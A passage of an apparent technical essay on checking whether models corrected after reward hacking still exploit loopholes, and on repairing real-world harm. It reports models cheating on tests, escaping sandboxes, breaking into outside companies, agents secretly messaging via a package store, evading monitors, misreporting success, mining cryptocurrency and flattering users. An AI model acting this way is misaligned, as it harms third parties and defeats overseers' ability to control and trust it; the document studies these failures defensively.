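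Until someone runs such a test, the cautious choice is to discard everything the affected model wrote, chose or scored, including work in which it did not exploit the reward. The developer can do this only if it has recorded which checkpoint and prompt produced each item. It can then redo the discarded work with the restored checkpoint.

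## Testing whether a corrected model still seeks loopholes

After correcting a model or rolling it back, a developer has to test whether it still looks for loopholes, and a good result can be misleading. Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5 before releasing it, but later wrote that the audits had not led it to expect misalignment as severe as it then found in a security exercise, where the model had attacked real systems. The audits had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its rules.

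The audits also failed to distinguish between two versions of the model. Anthropic had trained only one of them in environments that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The version without this training scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version more usable, so it became Mythos 5. Anthropic now considers the choice a mistake. A later test measured biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to suit what it is already doing. On a ten-point scale where 1 is best, Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, and a version with more impossible-task training averaged about 2.8.

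### Replaying the failure in simulation

Anthropic then built simulations of what had gone wrong. In one, the model had to find a secret piece of text but could reach it only by going outside the stated limits of the exercise. Another model, the automated auditor, simulated the environment and tried to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic counted an action as severe if the model faked an identity, planted a malicious file, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system. In another simulation, the model was given coding and data tasks that it could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

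| Model | Runs with a severe action in the security exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |

With 150 runs of the security exercise, chance could shift each rate by up to about 8 percentage points. Mythos 5 did clearly worse than the two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, but the difference between those two could be due to chance. The results also depend heavily on the scenario. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox, but it took severe actions in a third of the security runs.

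Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the auditor provokes misbehaviour, and nobody knows how often such conditions arise in real use. In every run with a severe action, the model had also correctly described its situation as at least partly fake. A model that is reckless only in simulations would be less dangerous than the rates suggest, but Mythos 5 had also described real systems as simulated.

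Another simulation copied parts of an attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out on the company Hugging Face. None of Anthropic's production models repeated the attack, but the Opus model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to hack rewards did in 38% of runs. The test can therefore detect the effects of such training, at least when they are strong.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a corrected model uses no exploits in n test episodes. If its true exploit rate is p and the episodes are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

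(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 episodes, the bound is about 0.1%. A model with that exploit rate would still use about 10,000 exploits in ten million episodes. To lower the bound to one in ten million, the developer would need 30 million clean episodes.

This calculation assumes that the test detects every exploit. If it detects only half, the bound doubles. It also assumes that the episodes are independent, which is harder to arrange. Suppose the developer tries 25 different loopholes 120 times each, and the model uses none of them. The 3,000 clean episodes cover only 25 loopholes. Even if these are a random sample of all similar loopholes, the model might exploit up to 11% of the rest.

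The developer can better test the correction by checking whether the corrected model cheats more than a control that never had the exploit. Zero cheating may also be the wrong target, as Wu and Tang's never-rewarded models showed. If the true cheating rates are 4% for the corrected model and 2% for the control, the developer needs about 1,100 episodes from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

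### Impossible tasks and planted loopholes

A developer can quickly provoke exploits by giving a model impossible tasks, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. In the benchmark ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the specification, so a model can pass only by cheating, for instance by adding a special case. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, 2026) ran ImpossibleBench on four recent models, which cheated on 78–100% of the tasks.

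Rates that high make it hard to tell models apart and, like Mythos Preview's, are weak evidence about ordinary work. Good results can be weak evidence too, because Anthropic now trains models on impossible tasks and rewards them for stopping. A model that does well on similar tasks might only have learned to recognise them.

Roth and colleagues' own benchmark leaves its 89 coding and command-line tasks solvable and adds a loophole. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) introduced this method with text-based games. In the newer benchmark, a script puts a folder called "admin" in the model's workspace, containing the reference solution and the grader's tests. File watchers record every read or write there, so nobody has to judge from a transcript whether the model opened the files.

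Each model attempted the tasks under five sets of instructions. The table shows the percentage of runs in which it opened the planted files:

| Model | No warning | Told to avoid any vulnerability | Told to avoid an information leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
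| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

The general warning about a vulnerability is the most realistic, because developers cannot name a loophole they have not found. The warning roughly halved the rate for every model except Gemini, whose rate rose, though the increase could be due to chance.

With the general warning, the models cheated more on harder tasks. But half of the first exploits came in the first quarter of an episode, so these models, unlike Claude 3.7 Sonnet, often cheated without first failing at an honest attempt.

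The watchers detect access regardless of the reason. In one run, for example, Gemini wrote that it had opened a test file by accident. The watchers also miss any loophole that Roth and colleagues did not plant, so the rates are minimums.

Benchmarks can give conflicting results for the same model. Among the four models run on every test, GLM-5.2 used the planted loopholes most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench. On another benchmark, EvilGenie, none of the four cheated more than 2% of the time. A developer who reported only one of these results could make the same model look either very prone to cheating or almost free of it.

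To test a corrected model, the developer could plant a version of the old exploit alongside loopholes the model has never seen. The developer should keep them all private, because later models may train on published ones.

### Estimating exploits too rare to observe

Ordinary sampling is unlikely to reveal an exploit that occurs once in a million episodes. The research group EleutherAI tried to estimate such rates with importance sampling, which makes the rare event common during sampling and then corrects the estimate with a probability ratio. Training algorithms use the same kind of ratio to reuse old episodes.

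EleutherAI trained a copy of the model, called the donor, to give exploitative answers without any reasoning. When the donor was then allowed to reason, it often wrote about exploiting the task. EleutherAI gave the opening words of that reasoning to the model under test and let it continue. The estimate is:

exploit rate = average of [ E × p(y) / q(y) ]

Here y is the opening, and E is 1 if the continuation ends in an exploit and 0 otherwise. The tested model would have written the opening itself with probability p(y), and the donor would have written it with probability q(y).

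Suppose the donor writes a certain opening once in 10 attempts and the tested model writes it once in 100,000, and a fifth of the continuations end in an exploit. About one attempt in 50 then produces an exploit, and each exploit counts as 0.0001, the ratio of the two models' rates for that opening. The estimated exploit rate from this opening is 0.02 × 0.0001, or two in a million. Ordinary sampling from the tested model would need about half a million attempts to produce one such exploit.

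The estimate is correct on average only if the donor can produce every opening that leads to an exploit. In practice, it may rarely or never write the most important ones. EleutherAI checked the method on GPT-OSS-20b as the model learned to exploit programming problems:

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
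| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |

The first estimate was about 100,000 times too low, although the measured rate was based on only two exploits. The last estimate is not a possible value for a rate, which can happen when a few attempts with very large ratios dominate the average.

The early estimates were too low because most early exploits looked accidental. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the exploits followed reasoning that contained no words like "cheat" or "bypass". The donor's openings led the model towards deliberate exploits, so the estimates missed the more common, accidental-looking kind.

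The trend in the estimates over the first few checkpoints was more useful, and correctly separated the exploit types that later became common from the rest. But this mostly meant distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models trained on other data, which is much easier than predicting what reinforcement learning will produce.

A low estimate therefore cannot show that a corrected model is safe, though a rising one would be a warning. The developer's uncorrected checkpoint might also be a better donor than EleutherAI's, though EleutherAI did not test this. The checkpoint already uses the exploit and reasons in much the same words as the corrected model.

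### Why a low exploit rate does not prove a changed motive

Even an exact exploit rate would not reveal why a model avoids exploits. Imagine a grader that gives 1 point for an exploit it misses, −1 for one it catches and 0 for an honest failure. On a task the model cannot solve, an exploit with a chance c of being caught earns on average:

(1 − c) × 1 + c × (−1) = 1 − 2c

A model that pursues only reward will cheat whenever it estimates that c, the chance of being caught, is below 0.5. Training with a good monitor might raise that estimate to 0.9, and the model would stop cheating, though its goal would be the same. If it later concluded that nobody was checking, it would start again.

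Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how far o3's honesty depended on such beliefs in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. In their task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it needed the tool to finish. They applied their two-copy method to a late checkpoint from the run without safety training. One copy learned that graders reward finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and it broke its promise 87% of the time. The other learned the reverse and broke its promise 9% of the time.

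This grader gap of 78 percentage points is up from 16 points at an earlier checkpoint, where the rates were 40% and 24%. A developer who tested only the late copy that expected graders to reward honesty would have seen a mostly honest model.

The beliefs have to come from training because a model may distrust a grader's preference stated in its prompt. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated such a prompt as a test and wrote the code in the style the user preferred. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps consistently favoured the authority each model had learned to please.

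A small gap would be encouraging but not conclusive. The documents may have failed to change the model's beliefs, or the model may seek reward only in situations the test does not cover. The method also cannot distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that wants approval now to achieve something else later.

### Audits for hidden aims

Auditors can look for a model's motive without specifying it in advance. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of this approach. The researchers used invented documents to teach a model that the reward models in training make 52 errors, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors and to conceal its aim. The model also began exploiting the other five, which is good evidence that it had learned to pursue high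 ratings in general.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that also had its training data identified its aim, while the team that had only the model's answers did not. The successful teams found the documents that described the errors, and a simple search could have reproduced the fastest team's solution.

When a model discovers an exploit during reinforcement learning, there is no such document for auditors to find. They would have to search its episodes and scores, and the aim may have developed from thousands of small rewards. The five untrained errors suggest a more direct test, which is whether a corrected model uses loopholes it was never rewarded for using.

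### Reading internal activity

Tools that examine a model's internal activity could reveal motives it does not write down. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor that found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. But a model can be aware of a grader without acting to please it.

Anthropic used two such tools on Mythos 5. One translates internal activity into a paragraph of text, which can contain fabrications. The other only scores how closely the activity resembles what usually precedes a particular word. Anthropic treats agreement between the tools as meaningful evidence. In this case, they provided only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state.

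The company puts more trust in a model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. But these can mislead too. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions in the original exercise when it could not read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning and did not reliably admit it when asked.

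### When the instructions are ambiguous

Some apparent exploits may be reasonable readings of unclear instructions. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra played chess against a strong program. The prompt described an evaluation of "your ability to play chess" and gave a point only for a win. A chess engine was available on the computer. Astra used it in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned it in its final report.

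Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a definition that mentioned the model's own knowledge and reasoning. Astra played five games without using the engine and lost them all. Hoang next looked for a shorter change that did not forbid the engine. When the prompt described a test of "your own reasoning" instead of "your ability", Astra used the engine in one game out of ten. These samples are small. No engine use in five games is consistent with a true rate of up to 45%, but even that rate is far below 20 out of 20.

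The result weakens the claim that Astra knowingly broke a rule in the original games. It also counts against the idea that the model aimed only for the stated reward, since it accepted losses that earned nothing when it could still have used the engine. But Astra may have taken the definition as a sign that someone would check.

Hoang had tried 41 wordings. A commenter, Brendan Long, objected that users can't try dozens of wordings to find one that works, because they need to know beforehand that a model will do what they intend. An ambiguous test can therefore still reveal a practical problem, even if it is poor evidence of a bad motive.

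The same doubt applies to some of the planted loopholes. The note in the admin folder said the folder held the solutions and tests but did not forbid opening them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. The watchers counted this as an exploit, as they would have if the model had hidden it.

### Rates for current models

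The widest recent comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026. As Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains, its reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using. Gray Swan's definition thus includes crossing boundaries as well as fooling a grader. The tracker and a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), give these rates:

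| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, so the average alone cannot show whether a model has one serious weakness or cheats occasionally in many situations. The low rate for GPT-6.2 Astra also doesn't rule out behaviour like its predecessor's in the chess games.

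Results from other tests vary. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tried to cheat in AISI's security tests, including GPT-5.4 at a rate of 14.1%. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic office and browsing tasks. But the news site Transformer points out that GPT-6 Astra is unusually good at recognising tests, so it may behave worse outside them.

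Evidence from real use avoids some of that problem. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 coding sessions and found that about 2% involved severe evasion of monitoring and about 2% involved severe misreporting of success. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* discusses a lower figure from OpenAI. In about one in 400 coding tasks taken from OpenAI employees' work, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to.

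### A test sequence for a corrected model

A developer could combine these methods in the following order, though the sequence as a whole is untested:

1. Prepare a control that never had the exploit, by returning a copy to an earlier checkpoint and giving it the same amount of training in repaired environments. Keep the uncorrected model as well. If a test cannot distinguish it from the control, the test is too weak to judge the correction.
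2. Before seeing any results, decide what counts as an exploit and how far the corrected model may differ from the control.
3. Run the original task with the loophole closed, then reopen it and restore the original prompt.
4. Plant loopholes that the model has never met, in tasks that it can solve honestly and in tasks that it cannot. Adding different loopholes is usually more informative than repeating the same ones.
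5. Run the tasks both with and without an explicit prohibition, to separate clear violations from readings of ambiguous instructions.
6. Give copies of the corrected model and the control opposite beliefs about the grader, and compare their grader gaps. Examine internal activity for signs that either model recognises the tests.
7. Measure relearning speed last, on separate copies, because this means training them on the exploit.

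If the corrected model fails, the developer should keep some loopholes unused for the next round, because the loopholes that exposed the problem no longer test unseen situations once the model has been trained on them. Repeated testing also gives a faulty model more chances to pass by luck. A model that exploits loopholes in 0.1% of episodes has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 episodes without an exploit, but a 23% chance of doing so at least once in five such tests.

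## Effects outside the training run that no correction reverses

Correcting a model does not undo what it has already done to other people. The model may have broken into someone's computer or given bad advice to users who then acted on it. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed break-ins by their models, and much of the damage could not be undone by changing the weights.

### Anthropic's four incidents

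Anthropic's incidents happened in cybersecurity evaluations, not in training. The models were playing "capture the flag", an exercise in which the player breaks into a fictional company's computers to find a hidden piece of text. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

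- In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials, gained access to several hundred rows of real data and deleted records. It continued even after recognising that the company was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
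- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the target was real.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covered every incident except the January one, and described them as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. In September, Anthropic revised that view, concluding that the models had explained away evidence that the systems were real and had recklessly pursued their task.

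Anthropic found no single root cause for the incident. It suspects that reward hacking in training contributed, but this is still a hypothesis. The model it trained on 80 faulty environments attacked simulated systems more readily than its ordinary models did. Anthropic also searched Mythos 5's training for biased reasoning. In 42.1% of the flagged episodes, the model argued that the tests would not check whether it broke a rule, which fits the hypothesis. But biased reasoning did not become more common as training went on, and only 0.5% of the flagged episodes contained the excuse Mythos 5 relied on in the incident, that its surroundings were not real.

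### Finding and telling the victims

Anthropic started looking for such incidents after OpenAI disclosed one of its own on 21 July. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents within a day. On 27 July it tried to notify the three organisations, but at first reached only two, neither of which had noticed the intrusion.

The search had missed a set of runs with internet access. Staff discovered them in August while gathering transcripts for an upcoming investigation by METR, an independent evaluator. The runs included the January incident, which by then was about seven months old.

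Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, including training episodes, for signs of internet access such as web addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents, but no others as severe. By September, Anthropic had notified everyone affected.

Like re-scoring, this work began with stored episodes, but its purpose was to find out whom the models had harmed. Lowering the Mythos 5 run's score would not have removed the package from the systems that had installed it or changed the security company's passwords.

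Anthropic also had to prevent further incidents while it investigated. It stopped its cybersecurity evaluations, moved the high-risk ones into stronger isolation and added a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they run. It built a similar classifier for the riskier training environments it had paused, and designed this one so that the model would not gain by learning to evade it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

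OpenAI had a larger incident in July 2026 while testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models must find and use security flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they exchanged messages through an internal store of software packages, found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

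*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many had already found a way to get the right answer by cheating, but expected the scorer to check how they got it.

OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the break-in did not raise the agents' scores. A developer looking only for undeserved reward would have had no reason to flag it. Yet OpenAI found that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, taken credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent also copied part of a private dataset into a public one.

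The break-in happened during evaluations, but the agents' unauthorised internet access had begun in training. On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. It tried to get around the restriction and failed, but other agents had succeeded by 26 May.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this kind of probing became more common over a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that the probing sometimes earned reward. OpenAI says this "may have contributed" to the July break-in. OpenAI did not train a second version of the model without those rewards, so their effect is unknown.

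Impossible tasks probably mattered as well. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could do more reasoning were also more likely to take part.

OpenAI missed several chances to intervene. One of its teams saw an agent using the message board in late May. In June, a security alert led staff to an evaluation whose agents were misusing the package store, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop it. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed the evaluations, and within days the agents were again using it to pass messages, as Rogero describes.

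### What the repair involved

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company detected the attack, closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced stolen credentials before anyone knew whose models were responsible. The company also reported the incident to the police, used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events, and advised users to replace their access tokens.

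OpenAI connected the attack to its own models on 20 July. That day its staff deleted 22 administrator accounts the models had created, disabled 311 software repositories the models had used for messages, and started rebuilding the affected computers. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and the company was notifying the services' owners.

By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down all work with the internal model's family and locked away the weights, though on 29 July it found another copy in use. Quarantining the model stopped it from doing more damage, but every other repair would have been needed even if OpenAI had deleted the model.

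On 19 July, agents from a different internal model found security keys that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access. Rolling the first model back to a checkpoint from April would not have removed those keys. An exploit can therefore help a later model through files left on a computer, even if the two models share no weights or training data.

The repairs also delayed other work. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold at the end of August.

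### Cryptocurrency mining during training

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on Alibaba's agent model ROME, describes a case that happened entirely within reinforcement learning. A firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, including some that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the alerts recurred over several runs, and their times matched episodes in which the model was using tools and running code.

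The model diverted some of the training processors to cryptocurrency mining. It also opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone bypass the firewall.

The prompts had not asked for any of this, and the tasks did not require it. *Let It Flow* describes the behaviour as a side effect of reinforcement learning but doesn't show that it earned reward, so it may not have been a reward exploit. If mining had no effect on the score, fixing a loophole in the grader would not have discouraged it. The developers would have had to penalise mining or train the model to avoid it.

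ROME's developers chose to create tasks with similar security risks, along with example solutions that avoided them, for use in later training. This might make ROME safer, but it could not recover the computing time already used for mining.

### GPT-4o's three days of flattery

A released model can do harm through what it says to users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

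One cause of the sycophancy was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up a share w of the total reward, the scores are:

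honest answer = 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.5 × w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering answer = 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering answer wins once w exceeds one third. Neither reward has to change for this to happen, only the balance between them.

OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not catch the problem. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company had asked testers to focus on tone and style but had not told them to look for sycophancy. Some testers said the model seemed slightly "off". But users had liked it in A/B tests, which compare how people respond to two versions, and OpenAI released it. Those tests measured much the same thing as the new reward, so they were unlikely to expose a model that had learned to win approval by flattery.

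OpenAI started returning users to an earlier version of ChatGPT on 28 April. The switch was quick because the company still had the old model, but it improved only later answers. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that in one experiment ChatGPT had applauded acute psychotic episodes. Someone who had received such an answer might already have acted on it.

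OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, though not all of them would have used the new version in those few days. If 100 million had, and one in 100,000 of them had acted on a harmful answer, that would be 1,000 people. The true number is hard to estimate because OpenAI's logs record what the model wrote but usually not what the user did next.

OpenAI promised to change its training methods and system prompts to discourage sycophancy, and to build more guardrails. These steps concerned the later answers of GPT-4o, which stayed available in ChatGPT until February 2026. To help people who had already received harmful answers, OpenAI could in principle have searched the conversations from those days and warned the users most at risk, much as Anthropic later searched its transcripts for victims. That would have meant examining a great many private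 conversations.

### What can be reversed, compensated or only disclosed

The possible remedies depend on what the model did:

| Best remedy | Effects | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse | New administrator accounts, working stolen credentials, deleted records with a backup | Anything that happened before the reversal |
| Compensate | Wasted computing time, staff time spent on repairs, deleted records without a backup | The original loss |
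| Disclose | Private data that strangers may have copied, bad advice that users have followed | Most of the harm, though people can protect themselves from more |

A single incident often has some effects that can be reversed, some that can only be compensated for, and some that are permanent. The library removed Mythos 5's malicious package within an hour, and the security company could replace its stolen credentials. Anthropic could pay the company for the time its staff spent on this. But nobody can undo the fact that the model accessed the company's database.

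If all copies of private data are on the developer's own machines, the developer can delete them, though the victim has to trust that it found every one. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent put private data into a public dataset, where strangers could have downloaded it. Deleting the dataset would stop further downloads but would not recover any copies already made.

Disclosure is more useful when it comes early. Hugging Face's users could replace their access tokens before anyone misused them. Anthropic did not warn the victims of the January incident for about seven months, because it did not know about the incident.

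Compensation has received less attention. Anthropic's July report says the company was helping two of the organisations with repairs, but does not mention paying for their losses.

### Why isolation has to come first

Correcting a model changes what it does in later episodes, but a single episode can cause lasting harm outside the training run. Developers therefore need to limit what a model can access before they know which exploits it will find.

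In Anthropic's first search, six of the 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500, so testing in advance is unlikely to reveal such behaviour.

Faster monitoring helps, but it may still be too slow. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The two steps could take an hour, about as long as Mythos 5's package was available. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, had it been running in July, would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. But it would not have helped against an attack that took only minutes.

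Instructions do not reliably keep a model within an exercise. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder to stay within the exercise. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it was three turns earlier. OpenAI found that its usual product setup and instructions can make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. With tens of thousands of agents running, even that reduction might not prevent every attack.

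Limiting permissions reduces the damage when a model ignores its instructions. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends familiar security measures, such as giving each program only the access it needs and using credentials that soon expire. OpenAI had given many agents the same credentials for its package store, and the agents used them to leave the first messages without exploiting any flaw. Stricter permissions might have prevented those messages but would not have been enough alone, because agents later found a way to communicate using only the access they needed to install software.

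A developer therefore needs several barriers that don't depend on one another. If two barriers each fail in one run out of 100, and the failures are independent, both fail in one run out of 10,000. But if both rely on the same package store, one flaw in the store could defeat both. OpenAI now runs risky code in isolated virtual machines and blocks network access at two separate levels. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan in September that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing across the industry.

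Anthropic now asks its evaluation partners to block internet access by default, check the isolation before every evaluation and make sure each task has a solution.

Some evaluations need internet access, so they can't be fully isolated. In a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August, testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions on real systems. For such evaluations of unreleased models, Anthropic plans to work out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its permitted scope.

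## Rebuilding breached computers as a model for cleaning AI models

When an intruder breaks into a computer, its owner can't be sure of finding every change the intruder made. Security teams therefore often rebuild the machine from a copy made before the break-in instead of trying to clean it. Checkpoint rollback follows the same reasoning, though weights are much harder to inspect than a disk.

### How responders clean up a breach

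*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) gives NIST's current guidance. Responders first contain the breach, for example by moving an infected computer to an isolated network. They then work out what the intruder did and which weakness made it possible, and check other machines for the same traces, because a superficial search can leave the intruder active elsewhere indefinitely.

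The next step is eradication, in which staff delete malware, disable stolen accounts and fix the flaws the intruder used. During recovery, they rebuild machines or restore them from backups they have checked for signs of the intruder. They fix the root cause before putting a restored machine back into use, and keep monitoring it afterwards.

NIST's *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery* (2016) explains why recovery can fail if it starts too soon. Responders should first know roughly what the intruder wants and be confident they understand how the intruder keeps access. If they restore a company's directory of user accounts while the intruder still controls an account that manages it, the intruder can carry on. Starting early can also alert the intruder, who may then change tactics. In the guide's ransomware example, staff work out when the infection began so they can choose the right backups.

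Replacing the hardware is a last resort. Nelson and colleagues say it may be necessary when the intruder is highly sophisticated and responders do not know everything the intruder did.

### The Barracuda breach

Customers of Barracuda Networks faced this in 2023. The company sold the Email Security Gateway, an appliance that scans a customer's incoming and outgoing email. *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability (CVE-2023-2868) Exploited Globally by Aggressive and Skilled Actor* (Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) describes the investigation by the security firm Mandiant. By 10 October 2022, a group that Mandiant believes was spying for China had begun sending emails with malicious attachments that let the attackers run commands on the gateway when it scanned them. Barracuda discovered the attacks on 19 May 2023, 221 days later.

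Barracuda sent out a patch the next day, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2023). The patch closed the flaw, but the attackers had already installed backdoors that worked without it. When Barracuda began releasing further patches to remove the backdoors, the attackers altered their malware within about a day so that it would survive. One malicious program hid every process whose name began with "Bar" from the appliance's own process list, probably to conceal a backdoor called BarracudaMailService.

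Barracuda then told affected customers to replace their appliances "regardless of patch version level" and offered the new ones free. About 5% of active appliances had shown signs of compromise. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, passed on the advice in *Barracuda Networks Releases Update to Address ESG Vulnerability* (2023) and urged customers to search for traces of the attackers.

Outside experts suspected that the malware had reached the firmware, the low-level software that can survive wiping a disk. Barracuda's stated reason was that it still saw malware running on some of the compromised devices after several patches. The hiding places Larsen and colleagues list are in ordinary software, such as scheduled tasks and startup scripts. Barracuda had tried cleaning the devices and could not show that it had worked, so it didn't need to prove that cleaning was impossible.

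A replacement appliance was not necessarily safe. TechTarget's *Mandiant reveals new backdoors used in Barracuda ESG attacks* reports that the attackers had prepared for customers to replace their devices. Mandiant found a backdoor it called Depthcharge on about 2.64% of the compromised appliances, mostly those of high-priority targets. CISA found that it was stored in a database on the appliance. According to The Register, the attackers designed it to infect a clean replacement when the customer restored saved settings from the old device.

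SecurityWeek's *Chinese APT Was Prepared for Remediation Efforts in Barracuda ESG Zero-Day* reports that the FBI called the patches ineffective, while Mandiant had found no new break-ins through the flaw since 20 May. The patches seem to have kept new intruders out without removing those already inside. Similarly, locking a test file stops a model from tampering with it but doesn't remove what the model has already learned from doing so.

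### Why responders replace what they cannot verify

A clean scan may not be enough. Suppose 100 breached appliances have received the patches, but half of them still contain a backdoor. A scan that finds 80% of backdoors will detect 40 and miss 10. Of the 60 appliances that pass, 10, or one in six, still have a backdoor.

If q is the chance that an intruder remains, L the loss this would cause and C the cost of replacing the device, replacement is worthwhile when:

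q × L > C

If q is one in six, replacing the device is worthwhile whenever a remaining intruder would cost more than six times as much as a new device. An intruder who can read a government's email would probably cost more than that.

The same rule applies to a model that has passed its tests after correction, but C is often much larger. A new gateway does the same job as the old one, so the customer loses little except time, whereas a restored checkpoint needs further training to catch up with the model it replaces. A developer may therefore reasonably keep a corrected model in a case where a responder would discard the equivalent device.

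### The same steps in model training

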